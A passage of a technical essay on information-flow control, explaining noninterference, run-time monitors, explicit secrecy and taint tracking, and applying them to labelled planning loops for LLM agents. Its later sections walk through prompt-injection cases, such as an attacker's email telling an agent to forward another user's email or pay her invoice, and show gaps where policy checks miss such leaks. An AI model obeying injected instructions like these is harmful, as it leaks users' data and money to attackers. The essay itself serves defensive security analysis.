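The risk depends on who can get such a program written. In CaMeL, the model that writes the program doesn't read untrusted data directly, so Mallory can't dictate these lines in an email. The model would have to produce them by mistake or be compromised. *We are Family* (Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld) similarly distinguishes trusted code from malicious code. It calls an implicit flow observable if the program performs a write in a secret branch and later outputs the result, and hidden if the information lies in a write that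 didn't happen. Tracking observable flows already improves on plain taint tracking for code by well-meaning programmers, but the paper also requires protection against hidden flows when the code is malicious.

### Stopping the run

One remedy is to stop a program before it writes to a public variable inside a secret branch. Austin and Flanagan (2009) proposed this no-sensitive-upgrade rule in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* as a run-time check for implicit flows that needs no analysis of the code beforehand. In the table, the run with the merger on would stop at line 2, while the other run would still publish "false". Only one run finishes, so the program satisfies termination-insensitive noninterference, though the stop itself can reveal one bit.

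Garby and colleagues apply the rule to conversations with a model. In LLMbda, their small programming language for agents, a program sends the model a message to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program sends a second message to set x to true, and in either case it then requests x. LLMbda stops the run at the second message. Relabelling the conversation as secret instead would not prevent the leak, because when the secret is false the program never sends that message and the conversation stays public.

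The rule also stops many harmless programs. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues point out that the rule ends a run even if the program never uses the variable again. Balliu and colleagues give the example of an app that stores the user's exact location in a temporary variable if the user is within a certain area. The rule rejects the app even though it never sends the location anywhere.

Austin and Flanagan's later permissive-upgrade rule postpones the stop. If a program writes to a public variable in a secret branch, the variable gets a third label, P, for partially leaked, which means that it might be public in another run. The program may continue, and may overwrite the variable with something harmless, but it must stop if it branches on the variable while the label is still P. Austin and Flanagan proved that every run that completes under the older rule also completes under this one.

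A programmer can avoid the later stop by marking `temp` as secret just before the test on line 3. The mark applies in both runs, so the label no longer depends on `merger`. Austin and Flanagan propose finding where these marks belong automatically, by first releasing a version that inserts a mark wherever the rule would have stopped the program. That version doesn't guarantee anything about information flow. Once new marks stop appearing, the developers can release the marked program under the strict rule.

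### Checking the program before it runs

A static analysis examines the program text, including the branches that a particular run would skip. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) describes a compiler that does this for variables with fixed labels. For each conditional, the compiler checks that the condition's label may flow to the label of every variable that any branch could write. If a check fails, the compiler doesn't certify the program.

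They showed that no procedure can decide exactly which programs leak, because it would also have to decide whether arbitrary computations halt. The compiler has to settle for what the text might do. For example, it assumes that this program could copy z to y:

```
if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

The assignment can never run, since x can't be both zero and nonzero. If the policy forbids a flow from z to y, the compiler still does not certify the program.

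Hunt and Sands later developed a flow-sensitive version, in which a variable's label can change from line to line as the analysis goes through the program text. For the four-line merger program, it marks `temp` as secret after line 2 and `note` as secret after line 3, whatever the secret's value. It then rejects publishing `note`.

The same analysis accepts some programs that both upgrade rules stop. In an example from Russo and Sabelfeld, a secret determines whether a variable becomes 1 or −1, and the program then branches on that variable to set it again. The static analysis treats the variable as secret from the first branch on and accepts the program because it never outputs the variable. The older rule stops the program at the first write, and the permissive rule stops it at the second branch.

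### What a purely dynamic monitor must give up

In 2010, Russo and Sabelfeld asked whether some better run-time rule could accept all the programs that the flow-sensitive static analysis accepts. They proved that none can, if it has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't look ahead. Its treatment of a command doesn't depend on the commands that come later.
2. It doesn't look aside. Its behaviour doesn't depend on what an untaken branch contains.
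3. It is sound, meaning that it guarantees termination-insensitive noninterference.
4. It is permissive, meaning that it runs every program that the static analysis accepts without changing its behaviour.

The first two conditions define a purely dynamic monitor. The proof uses a program like the four-line one above. When the merger is on, the run skips `note := false` on line 3. Removing that assignment gives a variant that always publishes "true". The static analysis accepts this variant, so by condition 4 the monitor must let it run. The original differs from the variant only in a branch the run doesn't take, so by condition 2 the monitor can't treat the two differently and must let the original publish "true" as well.

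If the merger is off, the run skips `temp := false` on line 2. A variant without that assignment always publishes "false", and the static analysis accepts it too. By the same reasoning, the monitor must let the original publish "false". The original program therefore publishes the secret in both cases, which violates condition 3.

Adding features to the programming language doesn't help, because the same counterexample still works. A run-time monitor can still be sound if it gives up condition 4. The no-sensitive-upgrade rule and a monitor that stops every program immediately both do this. The theorem doesn't apply to fixed labels, for which Sabelfeld and Russo had already shown that a purely dynamic monitor can be sound and accept more than the corresponding static analysis.

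This limit is different from Schneider's. A monitor can't enforce noninterference exactly, but it can enforce a stricter rule. Russo and Sabelfeld's theorem concerns how many harmless programs the stricter rule must reject. They left open how often such programs occur in practice.

### Looking at the branch that did not run

A hybrid monitor gives up condition 2. In Russo and Sabelfeld's design, when a program branches on a secret, the monitor scans the untaken branch for variables that the branch could have written, and raises their labels when the program leaves the conditional.

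With the merger off, the monitor finds `temp := false` in the skipped branch on line 2 and marks `temp` as secret. This makes the test on line 3 secret, so `note` becomes secret too. With the merger on, line 2 makes `temp` secret directly, and the monitor finds `note := false` in the skipped branch on line 3 and marks `note` as secret. The monitor blocks the publication of `note` in both cases, so the block itself reveals nothing about the merger.

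Russo and Sabelfeld proved that their hybrid monitors are sound and accept everything the static analysis accepts. The monitors also accept some runs of programs that the static analysis rejects. For example, suppose a program outputs a secret only when a public variable is true. The static analysis rejects the whole program, but a hybrid monitor can allow a run in which the variable is false.

The difficulty is working out what a branch might write. *A Virtual Machine Based Information Flow Control System for Policy Enforcement* (Nair, Simpson and colleagues, 2007) describes Trishul, a hybrid tracker built into a Java virtual machine. When Trishul loads code, it lists the variables that each branch can change. If it can't tell which object a branch would change, it adds the branch's label to a global label that applies to everything the program does afterwards. Labels can become more restrictive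 over time until the tracker treats harmless data as secret, so a trusted part of the system has to clear the global label explicitly.

Balliu and colleagues instead transform the program before it runs, using a technique called cross-copying that turns hidden flows into observable ones, so that a run-time tracker can follow the missing update. Both approaches need the text of the branches. A script written by a model contains that text, but when an agent requests one action at a time from the model, the alternative actions are not written down and cannot be scanned.

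### Running one copy for each label

Secure multi-execution runs the program once per security level, so it doesn't have to determine what a branch might write. With two levels, the public copy gets a dummy value in place of every secret, while the secret copy gets the real secrets. The system discards any public output from the secret copy. The remaining public output can't depend on the secrets because the copy that produces it never receives them.

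If the dummy value for `merger` is false, the public copy of the four-line program publishes "false" whether or not the merger is on. Multi-execution also handles the canteen menu, which the two-state monitor blocked after the agent had read the merger file. The public copy reads a dummy file and publishes the menu as usual. If the system runs the public copy first, a secret can't stop that copy from finishing. Russo and Sabelfeld's theorem doesn't rule out these results, because the public copy may execute a branch that the copy with the real secrets skips.

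The number of copies grows with the number of labels. The four combinations of T or U with L or H need four copies, and reader sets drawn from ten people allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labels. In an agent, each copy would need its own calls to the model, and the copies might randomly make different choices even when their inputs are the same. The system would also have to prevent two copies from sending the same email or making the same payment.

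Multi-execution can also change what a program does without warning. If the meeting time depends on the merger, the public copy announces the time computed from the dummy value. That protects the secret, but people may turn up at the wrong time.

### Timing and other channels

All these guarantees depend on what the definition counts as public output. Russo and Sabelfeld assume the attacker observes only the program's public outputs. Denning leaves out covert channels such as a process's effect on system load, and Nair and colleagues exclude leaks through timing and resource use.

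The omission could matter for an agent. Suppose Alice's agent reads the merger file each morning before it publishes the canteen menu. It publishes the menu at nine if the merger is off, but if the merger is on, it first spends an hour preparing a confidential briefing and publishes the menu at ten. The text of the menu is the same in both cases, and the agent satisfies noninterference as defined above. A colleague who knows its routine can still tell from the publication time whether the merger is on. To rule this out, the definition would have to count the publication time as public output. The agent would then have to publish at the same time in both cases, for instance by always waiting until ten.

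## Explicit secrecy, a definition of what taint tracking guarantees

Ordinary taint trackers ignore implicit flows, so they don't guarantee noninterference, even the version of it that ignores termination. Perl's taint mode and TaintDroid clearly block some flows, and in 2016 Schoepe and colleagues looked for a general definition of what such tools guarantee. Earlier research on program analysis used data dependencies to optimise code and rarely examined what they meant for security. Security researchers had mostly formalised the trackers themselves, but a description of how a tracker works can't show that it works correctly, because that requires an independent definition of correctness.

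They found one condition that came close, weak secrecy, which dates from 1999.

### Weak secrecy

Volpano (1999) introduced weak secrecy, which asks for less than noninterference. Take any run of a program, up to any point, and write down the assignments and outputs it performed, in order. Leave out the tests that decided which branch to take. This gives a new program without branches. The original satisfies weak secrecy if every program extracted in this way satisfies noninterference. With d for the extracted program, c for the original and m for the memory it starts with,

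WS ⊨ c exactly when NI ⊨ d for every run (c, m) →\* (c′, m′) that yields d.

If the file says "no", the program that publishes the meeting time yields this:

```
merger := read("merger.txt")
time := "3 p.m."
time := "4 p.m."
publish(time)
```

This extracted program publishes "4 p.m." whatever the file contains, so it satisfies noninterference. The program extracted from a run where the file says "yes" always publishes "3 p.m.", so it satisfies noninterference too. The meeting program therefore satisfies weak secrecy, although it leaks the secret. The program that copied the file's text into a note has no branches to remove, so its extracted program is identical to it. That program violates noninterference, so the original violates weak secrecy.

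In *Liberalizing Dependency*, Chaudhuri (2010) connected this to a 1977 description by Denning and Denning, who called a flow of x explicit if the operations that generate it don't depend on x's value. In a program without branches, the choice of operations never depends on a value, so any remaining leak is explicit.

A practical drawback of weak secrecy is that it edits the program text. Some languages allow a test to change a variable, as in `if (h := 0) = 0`, and deleting the test would delete the assignment too. Machine code is worse because a program can read its own instructions as data. Schoepe and colleagues describe a program that loads the number that encodes one of its own branch instructions, subtracts that same number, multiplies the result by a secret and outputs the product, which is always 0. If an analyst removes the branch instruction, a different number may be at that address.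 The subtraction would then no longer give 0, and the edited program would leak the secret even though the original does not.

### The function extracted from each step

Explicit secrecy records what each step does to the data, without changing the program text. To apply the definition, one first splits every configuration (a snapshot of the running program) into a state, which holds the data, and a command, which determines what runs next. In a simple language with variables, the state is the memory m and the command is the part of the program still to run.

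For each step of a run, keep the command fixed and consider what that step would do to any state s. This gives a function f, where f(s) = (s′, α) means that the step turns s into s′ and produces the output α. There are three basic cases, with ε for no output and m(e) for the value of the expression e in memory m:

- An assignment x := e gives f(m) = (m[x ↦ m(e)], ε), the same memory with x changed to the value of e.
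- An output of e gives f(m) = (m, [m(e)]).
- A test in an `if` or a loop gives f(m) = (m, ε), because it changes no data.

The combined function for a run of several steps applies each step's function in order and joins their outputs. It shows what exactly the same operations would have done to different data.

### The attacker's knowledge

Suppose the attacker sees the output and knows the extracted function. Which starting states are still possible? If out(f(s)) is the output part of f(s), then

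kₑ(c, s₀, f) = { s ∈ S₀(c) : s =_L s₀ and out(f(s)) = out(f(s₀)) }.

This is the set of states that agree with s₀ on all public data and from which the same operations would produce the same output. The smaller the set, the more the attacker knows. S₀(c) contains the states in which the program c could start. In the simple language c can start in any state, but in machine code it can start only in memories that hold its own instructions. This restriction handles the case of a program that reads its own instructions.

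Before the program does anything, the extracted function is f₀(s) = (s, ε), and the set contains every valid state that agrees with s₀ on the public data. A program c satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every function f extracted from any of its runs, however short,

kₑ(c, s₀, f) = kₑ(c, s₀, f₀) for every s₀ in S₀(c).

Outputs can only remove states from the set, so the condition is that the set never shrinks.

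The state s₀ doesn't have to be the one in which the run started. Consider the program `if l = 0 then output l × h`, where l is public and h is secret. It produces output only when l is 0, and that output is always 0, so it reveals nothing about h. Most taint trackers block it anyway, because h appears in the output expression. The extracted function is f(m) = (m, [m(l) × m(h)]). If the definition considered only states with l = 0, this function would always output 0 and the program would pass. With l = 1 in s₀, the output is h itself and the set shrinks, so the program fails the definition, just as it fails the trackers' check.

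For the simple language, Schoepe and colleagues proved that explicit secrecy and weak secrecy accept exactly the same programs.

### Why neither property implies the other

It would be natural to assume that explicit secrecy is a weaker form of noninterference. Two short programs show that it isn't. The first is

`if h = 0 then output 1 else output 2`.

Two starting states that differ only in h, say h = 0 and h = 7, produce the outputs 1 and 2, so the program violates noninterference. For explicit secrecy, start with h = 0. The test contributes nothing and the output contributes the constant 1, so f₁(m) = (m, [1]). Then

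kₑ(c, s₀, f₁) = { m : m =_L s₀ and [1] = [1] },

which is every state that agrees with s₀ on the public data. A run from h = 7 gives f₂(m) = (m, [2]), and again the set does not shrink. The program satisfies explicit secrecy.

The second program is

`if h = 0 then output h else output 0`.

It outputs 0 in every run, so it satisfies noninterference. But a run from h = 0 gives f(m) = (m, [m(h)]). Choose an s₀ in which h = 7. Now

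kₑ(c, s₀, f) = { m : m =_L s₀ and m(h) = 7 }.

The set has shrunk from all possible values of h to one, so the program violates explicit secrecy. The real program would never output 7, because it takes the other branch when h = 7, but the extracted function no longer contains the test. A taint tracker makes the same mistake, allowing the constants in the first program and blocking `output h` in the second.

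Schoepe and colleagues also identified a condition that both properties imply. It treats the result of every test as deliberately released by the program and forbids the attacker from learning anything more. This condition isn't equivalent to explicit secrecy. If the first program went on to output whether h = 0, the condition would allow it because the attacker would learn nothing new, but explicit secrecy rejects it, as practical taint trackers would.

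A program that satisfies explicit secrecy can leak far more than one bit. This one publishes a four-digit PIN:

```
n := 0; guess := 0
while n < 10000 do
  if pin = n then guess := n
  n := n + 1
publish(guess)
```

If the PIN is 4821, the run assigns `guess` once, when the counter is 4821. The same operations would publish 4821 whatever the PIN was, so the attacker's knowledge set stays the same size even though the real program publishes the whole secret. Chaudhuri defends such guarantees by arguing that they are meant for code the attacker doesn't control, and that no sane programmer would copy a value this way when a plain assignment would do.

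When applied to integrity, explicit secrecy guarantees that the operations in a run put no untrusted data into a trusted place. Untrusted data may still have determined which operations the program ran.

### What a single run reveals

A program without branches satisfies explicit secrecy exactly when it satisfies noninterference. Explicit secrecy is therefore also a hyperproperty, and no test on the outputs of one run can decide it. Yet taint trackers enforce it while monitoring one run.

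They can do this because they observe operations as well as outputs. Unlike noninterference, explicit secrecy compares the run only with others that perform the same operations, and the monitor has just observed those operations. Chaudhuri accordingly describes Volpano's condition as a safety property of traces. The two classifications are compatible because the classification depends on whether a trace records operations or only outputs.

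### Choosing what counts as data

The person modelling the system chooses how to split a configuration into command and state, and this choice can change whether a program satisfies the definition. If the whole configuration is treated as command, the state contains no secrets to reveal and every program passes. If the whole configuration is treated as state, the extracted functions include the effects of every test, and the condition becomes a form of noninterference.

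Less extreme choices matter too. Many languages have conditional expressions. The program `output (h = 0 ? 1 : 2)` uses one to output 1 if h is 0 and 2 otherwise, exactly as the first program above does. But if the model evaluates the expression in a single step, the extracted function outputs 1 or 2 depending on h, so the knowledge set shrinks and the program fails explicit secrecy. A model that runs the whole program in one step has a similar effect, because it puts all the program's branches inside the function.

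Schoepe and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the state should include every part of the configuration that directly contains secrets. They also want steps small enough to separate changes to data from changes to control. (For agents, Costa and colleagues treat the planner's state and the latest message as the command, and the tools' datastore as the state.)

A purely functional language has no memory that a program updates. It computes by simplifying an expression, which is both the program and its data. Schoepe and colleagues conclude that the whole configuration has to be either state or control, and that taint tracking for such languages is "not a very meaningful notion".

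This claim seems a little too strong, because Chaudhuri had already given a functional language a guarantee about explicit flows. In that design, checking which of two forms a value has counts as control. The type system rejects a function that returns a protected value unchanged, but accepts one that checks the value's form and returns only the result of the check. But the guarantee is easy to evade. A function can take a protected value apart, check each piece, and build an identical value from scratch. The type system accepts the copy, just as explicit secrecy accepts the PIN program. A functional language can therefore separate data from control, but the guarantee is only useful if programmers don't copy values in this way.

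### Deliberate release

Useful programs often have to reveal something that they computed from a secret. Schoepe and colleagues allow for this by marking some outputs as release events. The attacker's knowledge may grow at a release event, but must stay the same at every other step. If f is the function extracted so far and g is the next step's function, then

kₑ(c, s, f) = kₑ(c, s, g after f) unless the next step is a release event.

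In the paper's example, a server logs the requests it receives, and some requests contain passwords. Logging a whole request violates the condition. If the server instead removes the password, declares the remaining text released and then logs it, the log entry discloses nothing beyond what was released. The server also checks the password and returns either sensitive data or "access denied". This reply depends on the password only through a branch, so it needs no release. The definition takes releases as given, and a separate policy has to determine which are acceptable.

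### Proofs about real taint trackers

The definition makes it possible to prove that a tracker is correct. Schoepe and colleagues began with a tracker like those in Perl and Ruby. It labels an expression with the join of its variables' labels, ignores tests, and stops any program that tries to output an expression labelled H. They proved that if the tracker never stops a run from a given starting state, the program satisfies explicit secrecy for that state.

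The converse doesn't hold. The tracker stops `output h − h`, which is always 0, because it checks which variables appear in the expression, not what the expression computes.

They proved a similar theorem for machine code, using a tracker modelled on the ones in two binary analysis platforms, BAP and BitBlaze. Their version also handles programs that modify their own instructions, which the originals can't. A third proof covers a static analysis in the style of Andromeda and FlowDroid, which detect leaks in web and Android apps. The analysis uses a theorem prover to compare expressions, so it can accept `output h − h`.

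These theorems apply to the core rules of each tracker, but real tools add exceptions. Perl never taints the keys of a hash (a lookup table), so a script can remove the taint mark from text by using it as a key. The theorems also don't yet cover deliberate release.

### Shadow memories

A mechanism can also enforce explicit secrecy without labels on values. *Let's Face It* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues) gives every variable a shadow copy for public observers. When the program reads a secret into h, the shadow copy h′ gets a fixed default value instead. Each assignment then runs twice, once on the real variables and once on the shadows, and public outputs use the shadows. A program that reads a secret into h, copies it to l and publishes l therefore publishes the default value.

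This resembles secure multi-execution, except that the program runs only once, so the system doesn't have to coordinate several copies or stop them from repeating each other's actions. However, both sets of variables follow the branches that the real values select, so implicit flows still get through.

Shadow memories are more precise than labels. For example, a program might have an array with two entries, both 0. It writes the secret h to entry 0 if h is even and to entry 1 if h is odd, then publishes the other entry, which is always 0. A typical tracker marks the whole array as secret and blocks the output. With shadow memories, a shadow program runs with a default value in place of the secret. If the secret is 3 and the default is 4, the real program writes 3 to entry 1 and reads 0 from entry 0, while the shadow program writes 4 to entry 0 and reads 0 from entry 1. The shadow program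 therefore publishes 0, which is the correct output.

The paper proves that shadow memories enforce explicit secrecy for every program, and that they never change the output of a program that already satisfied it. They can still change the output of other harmless programs. With a default of 5, `if h = 0 then output h else output 0` publishes 5 when h is 0, although the original always publishes 0. A default of 0 could also crash a program that divides by a nonzero secret.

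The system can compare the real and shadow values before each public output and stop the program if they differ. A stop always means the program violates explicit secrecy, but the comparison misses a leak if the default happens to produce the same output as the real secret. The researchers built an Android version called DroidFace, which missed no leaks and raised no false alarms on the test apps they could run. It doesn't support all of Android, and they had to leave some apps out.

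### Observable implicit flows

Other trackers enforce more than explicit secrecy but less than noninterference. Balliu and colleagues define one such property, observable secrecy. Like weak secrecy, their definition extracts a program from each run, but it keeps the tests and substitutes a no-op only for the branches that didn't run. Observable secrecy holds if none of the extracted programs leaks secrets.

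If the merger file says "no", the meeting program runs its conditional assignment, so the extracted program still contains it:

```
time := "3 p.m."
if merger = "no" then time := "4 p.m."
publish(time)
```

This leaks the answer, so the meeting program fails observable secrecy, although it satisfies explicit secrecy. The four-line program with `temp` and `note` satisfies both, even though it publishes the secret. Each run skips one assignment, so the program extracted from that run omits it and publishes the same value whatever the secret is. The leak is visible only when the two runs are compared.

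The matching tracker uses a program-counter label and lets a program continue after writing to a public variable inside a secret branch. Balliu and colleagues converted JSFlow, a JavaScript monitor for noninterference, into such a tracker by disabling four lines of code.

The observable tracker accepts every run that the no-sensitive-upgrade rule accepts, and a plain taint tracker accepts every run that the observable tracker accepts. The properties they enforce aren't ordered in this way. For instance, `l := true; if h then l := h; output l` always outputs true, and it satisfies noninterference and observable secrecy. It doesn't satisfy explicit secrecy, because a run with h true yields a program that copies h to the output.

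*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, 2019) measured how much these differences matter in 56 real programs with known security problems, such as running an attacker's text as code or identifying visitors by their installed fonts. Tracking explicit flows alone detected most of the problems, but some privacy leaks in browser scripts also required tracking observable implicit flows. Hidden flows, like the one in the four-line program, occurred in only five programs, and tracking them revealed no further problems.

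Tracking implicit flows also increased the build-up of secret labels by more than 40%, and ignoring these flows reduced the work of tracking operations by a factor of 2.5. The researchers didn't claim that their programs were representative. Earlier work had already found every problem in the sample, so leaks that are hard to detect may well be underrepresented. Most of the programs also came from people who weren't trying to evade a tracker. The main exceptions were the browser scripts, some of which might be malicious, and these were the programs for which tracking explicit flows alone was sometimes not enough.

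## What taint tracking guarantees in an agent loop

To ask whether Alice's agent satisfies explicit secrecy, we first need to describe the agent as exactly as a programming language is defined. Costa and colleagues give such a description and claim that taint tracking enforces explicit secrecy and safety properties in it. The claim is close to right, but a calculation shows that their definition and their label check disagree on a simple leak. Both need a small change so that passing the check guarantees the property.

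### The labelled planning loop

In their model, one datastore holds everything that tools can read or change, such as Alice's mailbox, the company's files, Carol's inbox and the web. A tool f is a function that takes the datastore d and some arguments, and returns a changed datastore and a result:

f(d, args) = (d′, result).

The language model is a function from a conversation history and a list of tools to either a tool call or an answer. With labels added, the planning loop that connects the planner, the model and the tools works as follows:

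```
1   action := planner(message)
2   if action is Query(history, tools):
3       message := model(history, tools)
4       label(message) := label(history) ⊔ label(tools)
5   if action is MakeCall(f, args):
6       if policy(action) fails then abort
7       run f(args) on the datastore and keep its result
8       ℓ := label(f) ⊔ labels of args ⊔ labels of R(f)
9       label(result) := ℓ; label(x) := ℓ for each x in W(f)
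10      message := result
11  if action is Finish(answer): return answer
12  go to line 1
```

R(f) is the set of datastore variables that f may read, W(f) is the set it may write, and label(f) is the label of the decision to call f.

On line 4, the model's response gets the join of the labels on everything the model received. The basic planner offers the same tools whatever the history contains, so it gives the list of tools the lowest label. The response therefore has the context label. If the response is a tool call, the planner puts that label on the call and on each argument.

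Line 6 checks the policy before the tool runs. It aborts the run if the call violates the policy. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues instead sent the planner a message reporting the refusal, so the agent could try something else.

Lines 8 and 9 label the tool's result, which depends on both the data the tool read and the call itself. For example, a weather report for Oslo is public, but if the agent asked for it after reading a confidential travel plan, the report discloses part of the plan.

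Line 9 replaces the old label of every variable that the tool may write, so an incomplete R(f) can remove a label that is still needed. Suppose a tool adds a line to Alice's secret notes, and its developer lists the notes in W(f) but not in R(f). If the agent adds "buy milk", which is public, the loop relabels the whole file as public, although the old secrets are still in it. The notes have to be in R(f) as well, because their new contents depend on their old contents. For the same reason, R(f) has to include any variable in W(f) that the tool might leave unchanged.

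### The email example in the loop

Suppose first that Alice's mailbox holds only the emails from Bob and Erin, and that each email is a separate variable.

| Message the planner receives | Its label | Planner's action | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | T, everyone | query the model | labels the response T, everyone |
| Request to read the mailbox | T, everyone | call the reading tool | labels the result T, {Alice, Carol} |
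| The two emails | T, {Alice, Carol} | query the model | labels the response T, {Alice, Carol} |
| Request to send Carol a summary | T, {Alice, Carol} | call the sending tool | checks the policy, sends, and labels Carol's copy and the confirmation T, {Alice, Carol} |
| The confirmation | T, {Alice, Carol} | query the model | labels the response T, {Alice, Carol} |
| Answer to Alice | T, {Alice, Carol} | finish | returns the answer |

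In the second row, the loop intersects {Alice, Bob, Carol} with {Alice, Carol, Erin}. In the fourth row, even Carol's address carries the label T, {Alice, Carol}, because the model wrote it after reading the emails, although Alice's request had named Carol. Carol's copy keeps its label in the datastore, so an agent that reads it later under the same labels could not pass it on to Bob, who never received Erin's email.

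With Mallory's email in the mailbox too, the request to send is labelled U, {Alice} as before, and the loop stops at line 6.

### The two policies, separately and together

Written as a formula, the integrity policy on a consequential call is

label(f) ⊔ label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) = (T, any readers),

where a₁ to aₙ are the arguments. The confidentiality policy on a call that sends an argument through a channel, such as a group chat, is

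readers of the channel ⊆ permitted readers of the argument.

A developer can demand one of these, both, or at least one. For a tool that sends data, the four choices give these results:

| Situation | Integrity only | Confidentiality only | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted context; the Project X summary goes to Carol | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Trusted context; the same summary goes to Dana, the supplier | allow | block | block | allow |
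| Untrusted context; a false claim from a public web page goes to Carol | block | allow | block | allow |
| Untrusted context; Bob's email goes to Mallory | block | block | block | block |

The integrity policy alone lets the agent disclose the summary to Dana. Costa and colleagues point out that this is a form of robust declassification, in which a system may release secrets but an attacker can't cause the release. They assume that a release in a trusted context is intentional. This assumption is generous, since they also warn that models misread users' intentions when all the data is trusted. If Alice has two colleagues called Bob, the integrity policy won't stop her agent from writing to the wrong one, but the confidentiality policy will if he isn't a permitted reader.

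*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same Microsoft team, applies the integrity policy to consequential actions but lets tools that send data out satisfy either the integrity policy or the confidentiality policy. For example, Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel allows the post immediately if the context is trusted. Otherwise it fetches the list of channel members and asks the user for approval if any of them isn't permitted to read the message.

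Even the strictest choice leaves Mallory some influence. An injected instruction can cause the agent to abandon the task, because a policy can block calls but can't make the agent attempt them. It can also put a false claim into the answer that Alice reads. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential by default and check only tool calls. That default is unsafe in an application that displays images, because fetching an image can send data to an attacker. They suggest checking every action there as soon as the planner returns it, and Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved hosts as public channels.

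### Data that a tool reads for itself

The policy on line 6 has access to the call and its arguments, but the loop doesn't read the labels of R(f) until line 8, after the tool has run. If a tool fetches data itself, the policy therefore can't take that data's labels into account before the tool runs.

Suppose the agent has a forwarding tool that takes a message number and a recipient. The agent opens only Mallory's email, so the context label is U, {Alice, Mallory}. In the email, Mallory tells the model to forward message 1, which is Bob's, to her. Both arguments, the number 1 and Mallory's address, carry that label, so Mallory may read them and the call passes the confidentiality policy. The tool then looks up Bob's email and sends it to her.

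The integrity policy would block this call, but it has the same gap. If Alice asks her agent to pay the latest invoice, and the payment tool takes no arguments and finds the invoice itself, the call is trusted. Mallory may still have sent that invoice, with her own account number on it.

Costa and colleagues' example tools avoid the problem because they take the message text as an argument. A more general fix is to compute ℓ before line 6 and check it along with the arguments. The loop can do this without running the tool, because R(f) and the current labels are already known.

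### Rules about the whole run

Both policies depend only on the call the planner has just proposed. Costa and colleagues note that the loop could also record the labelled history and all earlier actions and check any condition on them.

For example, Alice might accept a few web searches after her agent has read confidential mail, but not an unlimited number, since each search could disclose a little. Her rule could allow at most three searches after the agent reads anything that isn't public. The monitor counts searches from that moment and blocks the fourth. A rule can also combine labels with the order of events, such as permitting a payment only if the agent has already got the account number from the company directory and the result had the label T.

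These rules are safety properties over labelled runs. The monitor can check them on a single run because the record includes the labels. But the record may be wrong, so a rule that requires a T label is only as reliable as the process that assigned that label.

### What the paper claims and what it proves

In their introduction, Costa and colleagues write that they "formally characterize the class of security properties enforceable" by monitoring and taint tracking, and identify it as a combination of explicit secrecy and safety. A characterisation would need both a soundness theorem, showing that every run that passes the check satisfies the property, and an upper bound, showing that no mechanism of this kind can enforce any property outside the class.

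The paper by Costa and colleagues contains neither. It adapts the definition of explicit secrecy to the planning loop and restates a lemma from Schoepe and colleagues that the function extracted from a run reproduces what that run did. The soundness theorems of Schoepe and colleagues apply to their own small languages, not to a planning loop. The second version of the paper appears to be the latest, and its publication page still lists only a preprint.

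"Explicit secrecy and safety" would be an uninformative upper bound anyway, because some safety properties guarantee more than explicit secrecy does. For example, the rule that an agent may not write anything public after reading a secret is a safety property, and it guarantees noninterference, which explicit secrecy does not. They mention this rule but reject it as too restrictive. The phrase is better understood as a description of the guarantee they chose, and one can test whether their loop provides it.

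### The definition applied to a verbatim leak

In the definition that Costa and colleagues adapted, the planner's state and the latest message belong to the command, and only the datastore d counts as state. The function g extracted from a tool call is the call's effect on the datastore, with the tool and its arguments fixed:

g(d) = d′, where f(d, args) = (d′, result).

Every other step leaves the datastore alone, so g(d) = d. The attacker sees all writes to public variables. An agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every run that starts from a datastore d₁ and yields the combined function g,

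g(d₁) =_L g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ =_L d₂.

The paper doesn't work through an example, so the calculations from here on are not its own. Take the agent with the secret merger file, and let it have one tool that reads the file and another that posts text on a public board. In d₁ the file says "yes" and in d₂ it says "no", and the two datastores are otherwise the same. Suppose the agent reads the file and posts its text verbatim. Starting from d₁, the run goes as follows:

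1. The planner queries the model, which requests the reading tool. The datastore doesn't change, so g₁(d) = d.
2. The loop runs the reading tool, which returns "yes". Reading changes nothing in the datastore, so g₂(d) = d. The word "yes" enters the conversation.
3. The planner queries the model, which requests a post with the argument "yes". Again g₃(d) = d.
4. The loop runs the posting tool with that argument, which gives g₄(d) = d[board ↦ "yes"].

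The last query and the final answer change nothing either. The combined function is

g(d) = d[board ↦ "yes"].

A run from d₁ yields a function g that writes "yes" on the board whether it starts from d₁ or d₂, so g(d₁) =_L g(d₂). A run from d₂ yields a function that always writes "no", which passes in the same way. The agent therefore satisfies the definition even though it has published the secret word for word.

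The label check would have blocked this run. The result of the reading tool is secret, so the context is secret, and so is the argument at step 4. The definition misses the leak because the secret passed through the conversation, which is part of the command. Once the text is in the command, the extracted function treats it as a constant, as if a programmer had typed "yes" into the code. The definition also misses leaks through planners that keep tool results in variables, because it counts their memory as part of the command.

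The definition still detects leaks that stay inside the datastore. If the agent uses a tool that copies the file directly to the board, the extracted function is g(d) = d[board ↦ d(file)], which writes "yes" from d₁ and "no" from d₂. But the confidentiality policy as stated would allow that call, because the call's only argument is the file's name. So in these two examples, the definition and the policy each miss the leak that the other catches.

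(There is a smaller discrepancy. An appendix gives a second version of the definition, based on the attacker's knowledge, and calls it equivalent. The main version starts its comparison from datastores that match the run's own public data, while the appendix allows any starting datastore, as Schoepe and colleagues do. An agent that posts the product of a public rate and a secret budget, but only when the rate is zero, satisfies the main version and violates the other.)

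### Moving the conversation into the state

By the rule of thumb that Schoepe and colleagues suggest, the conversation belongs in the state, because it directly contains secrets. So let the state be a pair (h, d), where h is the whole conversation up to and including the latest message. The command now contains only the kind of step that comes next and, for a tool call, the name of the tool. Writing h + m for the conversation with the message m added, the same four steps give

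1. g₁(h, d) = (h + model(h), d)
2. g₂(h, d) = (h + d(file), d)
3. g₃(h, d) = (h + model(h), d)
4. g₄(h, d) = (h + "posted", d[board ↦ arg(h)])

where arg(h) is the argument in the latest message of h. Step 2 now puts the file's contents into the conversation, whatever they are. If the model copies what it has read into its request, arg(h) equals d(file) at step 4, and the combined function writes d(file) on the board. From d₁ it writes "yes", from d₂ it writes "no", and the run violates explicit secrecy. The definition now agrees with the label check.

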